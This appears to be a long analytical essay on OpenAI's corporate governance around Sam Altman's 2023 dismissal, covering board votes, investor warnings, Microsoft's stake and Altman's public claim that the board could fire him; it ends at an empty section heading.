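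Loeber also argued that the dismissal would have been less likely if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, "or even just one of them", had stayed. The vote count does not support the claim that one would have been enough. A board of seven would still have needed four votes, and D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever were four. A single extra director could have stopped them only by changing one of their minds. If two of the three had stayed, a majority would have been five, and the four would have needed one more vote. Hurd's departure by itself made Altman safer on paper, because it meant the outside directors needed the vote of one of his employees. In November, Sutskever gave them that vote.

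## What investors were warned about

By the autumn of 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but neither it nor any other investor could vote on whether Altman kept his job. OpenAI had warned investors that its nonprofit would stay in control and that they might not get their money back. This warning appeared in a box at the top of the documents they signed, and OpenAI also published it on its website.

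### The four warnings

The 2023 version of this investor notice opens with three short lines set between asterisks, followed by a paragraph of contract language. *OpenAI's Fault Lines* (Collins-Burke, 2025) reproduces the three lines.

OpenAI began by warning that the investment was high-risk and that investors "could lose their capital contribution and not see any return". Start-up investors routinely sign similar warnings.

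OpenAI also warned investors that the company might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could put all its cash flow back into research without owing them anything. Investors could therefore receive nothing even if the business did well. For example, if the company brought in $5 billion more than its running costs one year and spent all of it on research, it would owe nothing that year to an investor entitled to a share of the payouts.

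OpenAI's operating agreement, the contract that binds the company's investors, also ranked the company's obligations. Under the passage quoted in Not For Private Gain (2025), the company exists to advance the charity's mission, and its duties to that mission and to the principles of the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI could still pursue profit, but investors had agreed in advance that these duties would come first in a conflict. The charity's board, which managed the company, would normally decide whether there was a conflict.

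The best-known and strangest line in the notice advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". TechRepublic and *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* both quote it. Legally it may be the least important line in the notice, since it only recommends an attitude, and investors gave up more under the precedence clause. Unlike donors, they kept a claim to returns up to their profit cap.

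### What was public in 2019 and in 2023

OpenAI's March 2019 post included a picture of such a notice, a big purple box. The notice used partnership terms, and the caption explained that "general partner" meant the charity and "limited partners" meant investors and employees. In the text of the post, OpenAI spelled out two of the four warnings, that the Charter took priority and that investors could lose their stakes.

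The text of the 2019 post does not include the line about a donation. The wording people now quote names OpenAI Global, LLC, which was formed on 28 December 2022, according to the counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed against Musk. That wording therefore cannot be older than the last days of 2022, just before Microsoft's largest investment.

Months before the dismissal, OpenAI stated on its structure page that the "primacy of the mission above all is encoded in the operating agreement", to which every investor and employee was subject. Not For Private Gain cites the page as updated on 28 June 2023, in a copy that the Internet Archive saved on 29 July.

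OpenAI had described the same priority to the tax authorities in its return for 2021, writing that it had required the partnership "to give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits for the other participants". It listed this requirement and its control of the general partner among the steps it had taken to protect its tax exemption. A charity can endanger its exempt status by putting its assets into a business run for private investors. The clause therefore had an ordinary legal purpose, which an investor's lawyer would have recognised, as well as an idealistic one.

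In 2023, outsiders had the warning on the front of the operating agreement and very little of the rest. The warning refers readers to Section 6.4 for details, but *Not For Private Gain* noted in May 2025 that the agreement was still not publicly available.

### What such terms do in law

Delaware gives the founders of a limited liability company great freedom to write their own rules. They can easily modify the managers' fiduciary duties, or even eliminate them (Weiss 2026, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*). *Not For Private Gain* interprets OpenAI's agreement as modifying these duties to match the charity's, with the mission and the Charter first. An investor could hardly accuse the managers of failing to maximise the value of his stake, because he had signed a contract that required them to put something else above it.

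An investor would also have struggled to enforce the duties that remained, because a charity's board controlled the company. Typically, only a charity's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of the board's duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

Investors still had some legal remedies. An investor could have sued for breach of contract if OpenAI had paid out profits without giving him the share he was owed. Delaware also does not let a company contract out of the implied duty to deal in good faith. An investor might have tried to show that the directors used the mission as a pretext, though proving that is much harder than proving they lost him money.

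Weiss doubts that special legal forms of this kind change much. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company may already consider safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. Start-up investors also seldom sue, because a reputation for suing founders is bad for business in Silicon Valley. This is a good argument about lawsuits, since a venture fund would probably also have lost in court if an ordinary board had fired its favourite chief executive.

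Venture funds usually negotiate board seats and vetoes before they invest, rather than relying on courts. Weiss observes that founders, investors or both typically control a start-up. OpenAI's investors differed from others mainly in that they invested without that control. The notice weakened a legal remedy that was already weak, and OpenAI's structure gave them no vote to use instead.

### From the notice to the chief executive

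OpenAI did not mention the dismissal of a chief executive in the notice, but the notice shows how little an investor could have done about one. To block or reverse a dismissal, an investor would have needed a vote on the board, a contractual right to be consulted, or a duty that the directors had broken.

Investors had no vote, and OpenAI had not disclosed any right of consent, so they were left with a claim for breach of duty. An investor whose $10 million stake lost half its value in the week after a dismissal could prove the $5 million loss, but the company never owed him a profit. He would have to argue that the directors had betrayed the mission, and the attorney general was the one with clear standing to argue that.

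The unpublished part of the agreement could still have contained a veto over the choice of chief executive. But no investor is known to have invoked one in November 2023, when it would have been very useful, which is good evidence that no such veto existed. That evidence was available only after the dismissal, so it could not have helped anyone predict it.

### Microsoft's position

Microsoft had the most to lose. It had pledged $1 billion around 2019, and Bove (2023) reported a further $10 billion in January 2023. By June, Robison put the total at $13 billion.

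In return, Microsoft got licences to OpenAI's technology and a minority stake in OpenAI Global, LLC. Collins-Burke puts the stake at 49% and cites Sacra, a market research firm, on the payouts. Microsoft was to receive 75% of the money OpenAI distributed until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 50% until it had received another $92 billion. By those figures, OpenAI would have had to distribute about $17.3 billion before Microsoft broke even, and another $184 billion before Microsoft reached its limit.

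Microsoft could be entitled to three-quarters of OpenAI's payouts and still receive nothing for years, because OpenAI had no obligation to make any.

None of this gave Microsoft a board seat or a vote on who ran OpenAI. Bove nevertheless wrote that Microsoft was "virtually in charge" of OpenAI until it was repaid, which was wrong as a description of Microsoft's formal rights. The two are easy to confuse because in most companies a large share of the profits comes with control.

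### Did investors believe the warnings?

OpenAI's rising valuation suggests, at first sight, that investors did not heed the warnings. Bove reported in February 2023 that OpenAI was on track for a valuation of $29 billion, and in June Robison called it a $27 billion company. By autumn OpenAI was arranging a tender offer, a sale in which outside investors buy stakes from employees at a set price, that valued it at about $86 billion. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* gives a range of $80 billion to $90 billion. The valuation had roughly tripled within the year, while OpenAI was still telling investors to think of their money as a donation. The sale had not closed when the board dismissed Altman.

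One explanation is that investors understood the risk and asked for better terms because of it. Some evidence from 2019 supports this. TechCrunch described the generous return multiple in the first round as a carrot for investors willing to tolerate a bit more risk. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan drafted *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020) the day after OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, and published it the following year. He wrote that if AGI did not come soon, the investors would lose their money and would have only themselves to blame: "They knew the risks." But he was referring to the risk that the research might not pay off. An investor could price that risk carefully and never consider that the board might fire the chief executive of a thriving company.

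Investors may instead have treated the notice as boilerplate. Warnings about high risk and lost capital are standard, and the precedence clause could pass for tax compliance. A fund's lawyers might have explained the purple box in a sentence. The donation line is harder to dismiss this way, because a remark about the role of money after AGI is not standard language. OpenAI clearly wanted people to notice it. Even so, an investor could notice the line without changing his bid, and the terms would still bind him.

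A third possibility is that investors believed the contract but expected to have influence outside it. Weiss argues that whoever supplies a start-up's money or computing power can sway even directors who have no stake in its profits, because those directors do not want it to fail. Investors could also hope that OpenAI would soften the terms when it next needed money. Critics already feared this in 2019, when Irpan recorded them asking how anyone could know that the cap of 100 times would not become 1,000.

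This explanation fits Microsoft best, partly because Microsoft did not depend on payouts. Weiss notes that large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups for strategic reasons, such as early access to new technology and new markets for their own products. Robison reported that by June 2023 Microsoft was already building OpenAI's models into its whole product line. Microsoft could earn a good return on its $13 billion through its own sales even if OpenAI never paid investors anything. The warning about lost capital was therefore less serious for Microsoft than it looked, and a crisis that interrupted its access to the models would have been worse than anything in the notice.

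Venture funds had no such second source of income. They may have priced in the risk or ignored it, and outsiders cannot tell which from the valuations. Suppose a fund thought OpenAI was worth $100 billion if its board never caused trouble, and half that if the board did. If the fund put the chance of trouble at 10%, it would value OpenAI at $95 billion. A fund that had never read the notice, but was slightly less optimistic about ChatGPT, could arrive at the same figure. A 5% discount is also impossible to detect in a valuation that triples in months. Even a valuation of $86 billion is consistent with a 14% chance of losing everything, if the company would otherwise be worth $100 billion.

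Investors who paid these prices for a financial return cannot have thought the board was likely to wreck the company soon. But they may still have believed that it could fire Altman. An investor who expected a smooth dismissal, with a capable successor and a calm staff, had little reason to bid less, so a high price is poor evidence that investors doubted the board's legal power to remove Altman.

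A private company's valuation also reflects only the investors who agree to buy. An investor who declined because of the notice would not have affected the valuation, and he could not bet against OpenAI as he could against a listed company. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* quotes a 2025 letter in which OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the unusual governance. The lawyers were defending a plan to change that governance, so they had a reason to stress the problem, and Bloomberg had reported that one of the rounds was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since a round can attract more money than it accepts even after some investors decline. The rounds also came after the board had fired Altman, so investors had already seen it use its power. According to OpenAI, everyone with equity in the company has held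 the same traditional stock since October 2025, including Microsoft, which had roughly 27% when the change took effect.

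## Altman's 2023 statement that the board could fire him

Investors had a warning at the top of their paperwork, but most other people who heard about the board's authority in 2023 heard about it from Altman. He discussed OpenAI's governance in at least half a dozen public settings that spring and summer, usually after interviewers asked about Microsoft, profit or his own power. He is known to have said outright that the board could fire him only once, on 22 June.

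### From "controls us" to "can fire me"

Kara Swisher interviewed Altman for her podcast, On with Kara Swisher, on 21 March 2023 and released the episode two days later. She read him a complaint by Musk that OpenAI had become a profit-maximising company under Microsoft's effective control. Altman said most of this was untrue, since Microsoft had no board seat and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Near the end, she asked whether he thought about the power that came with his work. Without mentioning the board, he replied that he thought more about what OpenAI would do, and that the responsibility was his "at some level" but was very much a team effort.

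Lex Fridman had recorded his conversation with Altman slightly earlier, in the week OpenAI released GPT-4, but the public heard it second, on 25 March. Fridman suggested that AGI might make Altman and a handful of others the most powerful people on Earth, and asked whether he worried that power might corrupt him. "For sure," Altman said, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. He wanted decisions about the technology, and about who runs it, to become more democratic over time. He said that control by any one person would be "really bad", and that he neither had nor wanted super-voting power or control of the board. These remarks covered most of what he would say in June, but did not include his statement that the board could fire him.

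Altman also told Swisher that he was not "a natural fit for CEO", and told Fridman that he had many quirks that made him a poor chief executive for OpenAI. Listeners who believed him might have thought the board could replace him without much trouble.

In early May Altman gave two interviews for TIME's cover story on OpenAI. In *Read TIME's Interview With OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Felsenthal asked why the public should trust a for-profit company to put the good of the world ahead of profit. Altman objected that OpenAI was a nonprofit, with "full control and governance" over a subsidiary that could make a limited amount of money. He did not discuss who could remove him in his answer.

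Altman gave his most formal account of OpenAI's structure to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. His written testimony covered the charity's control, the independent directors and the profit caps, but not the hiring or firing of executives. He also told the senators that he had no equity in OpenAI. In 2026, a lawyer for Musk accused him in court of failing to disclose an indirect interest through another company (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This was probably the interest through Y Combinator that Altman had called "immaterial" in June 2023.

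Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang interviewed Altman on stage at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco on 22 June 2023. He had just returned from a world tour on which he met many national leaders. Chang remarked on how much power he had and asked why anyone should trust him. Analytics India Magazine's *Sam Altman Already Knew He was Going to Get Fired* recorded the question after his dismissal.

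"You shouldn't," Altman replied. In Fast Company's version, he added that nobody should trust any one person here. He said that he had no super-voting shares and that the board could fire him, which he thought was important. He also said that the technology's benefits and governance belonged to humanity as a whole, and that people should not trust one company "and certainly not one person". According to Analytics India Magazine, he also wanted the board to eventually become democratic and include all of humanity. Fast Company's version does not include this idea, but the idea fits what he had told Fridman in March.

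In his reply to Chang, Altman offered the board as something people could rely on instead of his character, with humanity at large eventually taking over that role. He did not explain how humanity would choose a director. Fast Company added "Good luck with that" when it introduced his call for democratic control.

The remark was easy to miss in the coverage that followed. Fast Company put it last in a list of seven quotations. Robison wrote mainly about Altman's money and noted that he sat on the nonprofit's board, but did not mention that this board could dismiss him. Bloomberg's own news report, which the Miami Herald carried, included a joke about a cage match between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg but did not mention the board.

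Chang also interviewed Altman backstage that day for The Circuit's *Microsoft & OpenAI CEOs* (2023), released on 18 August. When she asked whether he could turn the AI off if he wanted to, he said that OpenAI could shut down its data centres, but that the real kill switch was its safety practices, such as tests and outside audits. Asked how much control Microsoft had, he said the company was not for sale. He did not mention the board in either answer, and he seems not to have spoken publicly about its power over him again before it dismissed him.

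Guest and Meaker (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* that Altman had presented OpenAI's structure as a firebreak while he toured the world. This fairly describes his repeated remarks about nonprofit control. But his explicit statement that the board could fire him was only a sentence or two, made on a single morning in the Bloomberg interview they quote.

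### The reassurance as an argument

Altman answered Chang in a few short sentences and left his listeners to supply much of the reasoning. For the board's power to make up for a lack of trust in him, six things would have to be true:

1. People should not trust any one person with this technology. Altman said this in June, and nearly as plainly in March.
2. Altman holds no votes that block his removal. He stated this in June by saying that he had no super-voting shares.
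3. The board may remove him. He stated this in June.
4. The directors are independent of him. He stated part of this elsewhere, when he told the Senate that most directors were independent, but he did not say of whom.
5. The directors would learn what they needed to know. He left this unsaid.
6. A removal would last. He left this unsaid too.

The conclusion is that people need not trust Altman, because if he went wrong the directors would notice, dismiss him and keep him out.

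Altman might object that he never claimed the board's power was enough. He called it "important", which could mean only that it was necessary. He had also told Swisher that companies like his needed regulation, and told TIME that people should be sceptical of any company that asked for it. On this reading, he needed only the first three premises, and his answer was modest and correct.

But Chang had asked for a reason to trust Altman. The directors' right to fire him would give the public little protection if they could not find out what he was doing, or could not keep him out after firing him. Anyone reassured by his answer was relying on all six premises, whether or not Altman meant to assert them.

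All six have to be true at once. An outsider who accepted the first three and gave each of the other three an independent 80% chance of being true should have put the chance of all six at about 51%.

The fourth premise was already doubtful by July, because half of the directors worked at OpenAI. The events of November disproved the sixth. The second, third and fifth need a closer look.

### His vote and the board's right

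Altman was right that he had no super-voting shares. No stake in OpenAI carried a vote on the directors, so its structure could not have given him shares that protected him from dismissal. The bylaws could have protected him, for example by requiring his consent before the board could dismiss him at a meeting, but they didn't.

Altman had an ordinary seat on the board, and its effect on a vote to dismiss him changed within weeks of the summit. With seven directors, the seat made no difference. Four of the other six had to agree to dismiss him, and those six would still have needed four votes for a majority if he had not been a director.

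After Hurd left, the board had six members, and removing Altman still required four votes, now from only five colleagues. If he had not been a director, three votes would have been enough, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have dismissed him by themselves. If everyone attended, his one ordinary vote therefore raised the share of his colleagues who had to vote against him from 60% to 80%.

Chief executives often sit on their own boards, and Altman's seat was public knowledge, so he was not concealing anything. The second premise was true in June and stayed true, but it was less reassuring by mid-July.

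Altman's board seat also gave him a say in who joined the board. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 that the board had shrunk from nine to six "and then we couldn't agree on who to add". His account confirmed a deadlock that outsiders could only suspect in 2023, though he did not say who had blocked whom.

Altman said in March 2023 that he did not want control of the board, a claim that is harder to check. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes an email that Brockman and Sutskever sent him during the founders' negotiations over OpenAI's future structure. They wrote that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons kept changing. Altman explained in court that he had been thinking of running for governor at the time. The email shows that two of his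 fellow directors had once had doubts about his ambitions, unknown to the public, but not that he wanted to control the board in 2023.

The third premise is the strongest of the six. Altman had a motive to stress the board's power, because doing so helped him answer an awkward question. But he was a director and in a good position to know the rules, and the bylaws on file in California confirmed what he said.

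Altman's use of "can" caused some of the later confusion, because the word fits both the legal power to remove him and the power to do so in practice. The third premise covers only legal power, but a listener at the summit could easily have heard a promise about practical power too, which the sixth premise covers.

### What the directors would have had to know

OpenAI's directors could fire Altman without a legal ground, but they needed enough information to judge whether they should. Like most outside directors, those at OpenAI depended on managers to tell them what was happening there, and the most senior manager was Altman, whom they were supposed to oversee.

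In 2023 the public knew very little about what the board was told. OpenAI had described the decisions the directors could make, such as determining when it had reached AGI, but not the reports they received before making them. The bylaws entitled directors to notice of special meetings, which is different from notice of a new product. An outsider could reasonably assume that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever knew what was happening inside the company, but had no public basis for assuming the same of the other directors.

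Altman told Swisher in March 2023 that the government should have insight into the capabilities of OpenAI's latest models, released or not. He said it should also see how the company audited its systems, collected its data and tested for dangerous behaviour, as well as its internal plans when it began a large training run. He suggested "government auditors sitting in our buildings". No comparable public list is known for OpenAI's own board, which, unlike the government overseer he described, already existed. A careful listener could have noticed the omission at the time.

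In May 2024, Helen Toner said on The TED AI Show podcast that the board had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). If she is right, OpenAI made its most important product launch without telling the board beforehand, almost seven months before Altman cited the board's oversight as a reason for calm.

She also said, according to Shibu in *Former OpenAI Board Member Reveals Why She Had CEO Sam Altman Fired*, that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund for young AI companies, while he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. According to her, the board took so long to act because he always had an innocuous explanation.

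Toner had voted to fire Altman and was defending that vote. OpenAI responded by citing a review which found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. This response addressed the directors' motives but not whether they had read about ChatGPT on Twitter.

Altman told TIME that the response to ChatGPT had surprised him less than people might think, because OpenAI had expected it to excite the public. That makes it harder to excuse not telling the board beforehand. A possible defence is that a board does not need advance notice of every product. Altman told Fridman in 2023 that what mattered about ChatGPT was its ease of use, rather than the model underneath, so perhaps nobody at OpenAI thought the board needed to know about the launch.

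Toner's broader complaint gained support in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that former directors testified they had removed Altman over his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". The Mendocino Voice lists four witnesses who said under oath that he had lied, misled or deceived them: Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever and Murati are hard to dismiss as partisans of the old board, since both had signed the staff letter demanding his return. Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and regretted the "misunderstandings". The testimony supports Toner's complaint about Altman's general candour, but it does not settle the story about Twitter.

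The board had said much the same in its dismissal notice, where it wrote that Altman's lack of candour was hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities. Its official reason for firing him was, in effect, that the fifth premise had failed.

The directors could still fire Altman because they learned from staff, though late, what they felt they needed to know. Toner said that two executives had given the board screenshots and other documents. According to Quartz (2026), Sutskever testified that he had gathered evidence of what he saw as a pattern of deception.

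Sutskever's role complicates the usual advice about independent boards. As an employee, he weakened the case that the directors were independent of Altman, but he was also well placed to see things that outside directors could not. A board of only outsiders would have looked better on the fourth premise but might have done worse on the fifth.

The audience in June 2023 had no access to this information. An outsider could have noticed that Altman had said nothing about what the directors knew, but could not have found out that the directors felt badly informed.

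### How Altman later judged his own claim

Soon after his return, Altman conceded in an interview that "clearly, our governance structure had a problem" and said the best fix would take a while. PC Gamer quoted the interview in *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions*.

At Davos in January 2024, the Bloomberg journalist Brad Stone raised Altman's old remark about being fired. Altman replied that he had been "super caught off-guard" but that "this is the structure", and that the board "did have all of the power there". Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*, reports that Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, then interjected that pressure from employees had brought him back. The two statements are consistent only if Altman meant legal power. He also said that whoever oversaw him needed "some accountability too", and called this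 a clear issue with what had happened. He had not raised the board's own accountability in June 2023, when he praised its ability to hold him accountable.

On a panel that Thursday, Altman made the more damaging admission that OpenAI had known its board was too small and lacked the experience it needed, but the year had been so wild that "we sort of just neglected it" (Fortune, 2024). He did not say when OpenAI had realised this. If it was before 22 June, he had pointed the public to a safeguard that he knew needed fixing. The number of directors was public, so outsiders could have judged the board's size for themselves, but they could not have known that OpenAI's chief executive had doubts about it too.

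Altman's fullest reassessment came in March 2024, when Fridman asked whether he trusted himself with the power that building AGI first would bring. Much as he had in 2023, Altman first said that neither he nor anyone else should have total control over OpenAI or AGI. He then said that, as many people had observed, the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". He admitted that it was now harder to look Fridman in the eye and say that "the board can just fire me".

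Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, was one of those many people. In Guest and Meaker's article the previous November, as Altman returned, he said of the June remark, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad". Altman did not go quite that far. He stood by the first three premises, gave up the sixth, and repeated that he had never wanted super-voting control. He defended his conduct, saying that he had accepted the board's decision at first and could explain why it was all right to fight it later. He did not mention the fifth premise in that answer. He now looked to governments for protection, and thought they should set the rules so that no company had to make such decisions.

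Fridman suggested a kinder interpretation, in which people outside the boardroom also keep some power and so stop the board from becoming too strong. Altman agreed that a balance of power was good. That may be so, but it differs from the safeguard he had described in June 2023. The public would be relying on the staff's consent as well as the board's judgment, and nobody had mentioned the staff in June.

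Altman returned to the firing in *Reflections*, an essay from early 2025. Zvi's *OpenAI #10* quotes his description of being "fired by surprise on a video call". Altman also wrote in the essay that good governance "requires a lot of trust and credibility". This is hard to reconcile with his answer to Chang, in which governance was supposed to make trust in any one person unnecessary. The later statement is probably closer to the truth, since directors who cannot believe their chief executive have trouble overseeing him.

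Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit in Oakland on Tuesday 12 May 2026. Musk was asking the court, among other things, to remove Altman from the company's leadership (Fortune, 2026), as the board had tried to do. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, played the jury the March 2024 clip about the governance failure. Under later questioning by OpenAI's own lawyer, Altman said that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board.

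That is accurate, and more favorable to the old arrangement than what he had told Fridman. It presents his return as another decision by a board that still had its full powers. But he also testified that he had agreed to come back only if the old board left and OpenAI appointed a new one that was stable and "would work with me". The directors did vote for his return, on terms that required most of them to give up their seats. His answer in court adds a legal detail to his 2024 admission but does not retract it.

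Molo also pointed out that Altman was now chief executive of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, and asked whether he could fire himself if he misbehaved. The question was a little unfair, because that decision belongs to the directors, not the chief executive. Altman resisted the question for a while, according to The Mendocino Voice, and then said, "I have no present intent of doing so."

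## What outsiders said about whether the power was real

People outside OpenAI often argued in 2023 about who controlled it, focusing mostly on Microsoft and money. Hardly anyone discussed whether the board could dismiss Altman, even after he raised the subject himself. The arguments about control still matter because, if Microsoft or Altman had really been in charge, the board's right to fire him would have meant little in practice.

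### Musk's charge against Microsoft

Elon Musk was the most vocal doubter. In December 2022, soon after buying Twitter, he learned that OpenAI had access to Twitter's database for training. He paused that access and tweeted that he needed to understand more about OpenAI's "governance structure" and revenue plans, as Fortune (2022) reported. In 2020, he had complained that he had no control over OpenAI and very limited insight into it.

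On 17 February 2023, Elon Musk tweeted that OpenAI, which he had meant as an open-source, non-profit counterweight to Google, had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Two weeks earlier, Bove (2023) had already called Microsoft "virtually in charge" in *Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT ‘breaks capitalism’*, without attributing the view to anyone.

*Elon Musk lashes out at the ChatGPT sensation he helped create* (Hetzner, 2023) covered the tweet the same day. Hetzner also reported OpenAI's account on its website that a nonprofit governed the company and had ultimate control over its intellectual property, and he did not say which view was right. A photo caption in the article, however, stated as fact that Microsoft was "now effectively controlling the company".

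Musk also complained in March that he was confused about how a nonprofit to which he had given about $100 million had become a for-profit worth $30 billion. "If this is legal, why doesn't everyone do it?" he tweeted (quoted in Prakash, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*). By May he was putting his contribution at roughly $50 million, according to Fortune (2023). His complaint was about whether a charity may turn donations into a business, which is a separate question from who could dismiss the chief executive.

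### Altman's reply to Swisher

Kara Swisher asked Altman about the February tweet in their March interview for On with Kara Swisher. She was sceptical herself. She called OpenAI "very much for profit and a hundred percent scarier" in her introduction to the episode, then said she was kidding, and then said she wasn't.

Altman answered that most of the tweet was untrue. He said that Microsoft did not control OpenAI or even have a seat on its board, and that OpenAI was an independent company whose unusual structure let it make very different decisions from most companies. He conceded that OpenAI no longer released everything as open source, and said its original policy had been a mistake.

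Swisher then turned from control to profit, and Altman explained the cap. A few minutes later she came back to the danger of big companies controlling AI, and to Microsoft. Altman repeated that Microsoft was a big investor but "not even a board member", and claimed full independence from it.

This was a good reply about votes. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, and Microsoft had no say in that. Even with a seat, Microsoft would have had only one vote among several. If Musk meant that Microsoft could pick OpenAI's chief executive or overrule its directors, he was wrong, for the reasons Altman had given Swisher.

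But a company can control another without any votes if the other cannot manage without it. Musk had just shown this on a small scale. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and no longer owned a stake, yet in December he decided on his own to cut off a source of its training data. Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's money and also the computing power its models ran on, which was far harder to replace than the data.

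Altman came close to admitting this in the same interview. When Swisher suggested that OpenAI could not have worked as a nonprofit, Altman replied that it could if someone wanted to give it tens of billions of dollars in nonprofit capital. Nobody had offered, so OpenAI needed investment on that scale from Microsoft, regardless of how many board seats Microsoft held.

### The claim about dependence

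In April, Musk made a slightly weaker claim than he had in February, telling the television host Tucker Carlson that Microsoft had "a very strong say, if not directly controls" OpenAI. He first gave some reasons in an interview with CNBC's David Faber on 16 May.

Elon Musk worried that Microsoft had more control than OpenAI's leaders realised. According to B&T's *Musk Worried About Microsoft Control Of OpenAI*, he said Microsoft's investment had given it rights to all of OpenAI's software, the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and everything needed to run the models. TweakTown quotes his conclusion that "at any point, Microsoft could cut off OpenAI".

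This is a better argument than the tweet. If Microsoft stopped supplying computing power, OpenAI would have trouble keeping ChatGPT running. Microsoft could keep selling products built on OpenAI's models, because it has its own copy and the right to use them. Since Microsoft would suffer less from a break, it has more leverage in any disagreement, including one over who should run OpenAI. Musk seems not to have drawn that last conclusion himself, but it follows easily from the rest of his argument.

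Musk's argument could have been true even if Microsoft had no board seats, no votes and no right to be consulted. Altman could not have rebutted it by repeating that he considered OpenAI independent, since Musk's point was that its leaders had not noticed how dependent they were. In fairness to Altman, he was answering a tweet in March, two months before Musk explained his argument to Faber.

Musk's "at any point" was probably an exaggeration unless Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI let it walk away whenever it liked. Outsiders had not seen the terms, so neither Musk nor his critics could prove the point in public. Walking away would also have hurt Microsoft, which was building OpenAI's models into its own products and would need OpenAI's staff to make the next generation.

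OpenAI could also point out that Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI. But that exclusion would have helped OpenAI little in a dispute in 2023, when the licences covered every model it had.

These replies suggest that a sudden cut-off was unlikely, but that Microsoft still had influence. The two companies badly needed each other, so both had reason to give way, and OpenAI constantly needed more money. In a Financial Times interview shortly before his dismissal, quoted by Fanatical Futurist, Altman said he hoped Microsoft would keep investing, because "training expenses are just huge".

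Musk was not a neutral observer. Prakash cites a Semafor report that Musk had offered to lead OpenAI and left after it turned him down, and by the spring he was talking about building a competitor to ChatGPT. That is a good reason not to take his word, but his argument about dependence relied on public facts about who supplied OpenAI's computing power and most of its capital.

The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar claim on the same day as the Faber interview. Altman had opened his Senate testimony by pointing out that a nonprofit governed OpenAI. Marcus, who testified alongside him, called the company "largely beholden to Microsoft" and complained that it was caught up in a battle of search engines that "routinely make things up", according to GeekWire.

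"Beholden" was apt, because a board can owe a great deal to a company that has no vote on it. Marcus's evidence was weaker than Musk's because he inferred Microsoft's influence from OpenAI's behaviour, and a charity that needed billions of dollars might have rushed into search without pressure from its investor. Bove had the same difficulty with former employees who told Fortune they had left over "cultural and strategic shifts". Their accounts were evidence that OpenAI had changed, but its own directors might have wanted that change.

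### Microsoft's case for the board

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected Musk's charge on CNBC that same Tuesday. He called it "factually not correct" and said that a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, while Microsoft had a "noncontrolling interest" and a good commercial partnership, according to a report that Newsio (2023) reprinted. Business Insider's *Elon Musk claims Microsoft 'controls' OpenAI* (2023) reports that he also said Microsoft was, as far as he knew, the only for-profit company comfortable with a nonprofit and its board controlling technology, and that he would welcome others doing the same.

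Nadella treated the board's power as real and took some credit for accepting it. He had read the contracts, which makes him a better witness than Musk on formal rights, but he also had a reason to deny controlling OpenAI. B&T reported that Microsoft had structured its $10 billion investment in a way that avoided an antitrust review, and claiming control might have invited one. Like Altman, he was accurate about votes but said little about OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. In September, Fortune (2023) was still reporting the dispute as one between Musk and the two chief executives.

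Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the most enthusiastic case for the nonprofit. *Non-profit motives* reports that he spoke on a panel in Paris with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, on 10 November, a week before the dismissal. After contrasting the owners of OpenAI and Meta, Smith asked the audience which they would trust more, a nonprofit or "a for profit company that is entirely controlled by one human being".

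Smith was talking about Mark Zuckerberg, whose super-voting shares protect him from Meta's other shareholders. The comparison works only if nobody could control OpenAI in the same way, and the main thing preventing Altman from doing so was the directors' power to dismiss him. Smith's argument therefore depended on that power, although he praised OpenAI's ownership and did not mention dismissal.

Half of the directors worked for OpenAI, including Altman, which raised an obvious question about the board's independence. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, told VentureBeat that an independent majority was "another safeguard" OpenAI was trying to build in, but she meant directors who held no equity, and Altman met that test. She was discussing how the board would decide that OpenAI had reached AGI, and she thought people might not know whether OpenAI had set things up the right way until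 the board made that decision.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was one of OpenAI's more determined critics. In March her organisation had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company. She thought OpenAI lacked a diversity of perspectives, but she didn't want to argue about the size or diversity of its board. She told VentureBeat that debating who should declare AGI only lent support to the claim that AGI was possible. That is a reasonable objection to a debate about AGI, but it also meant she had no interest in examining the board.

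### A danger to investors

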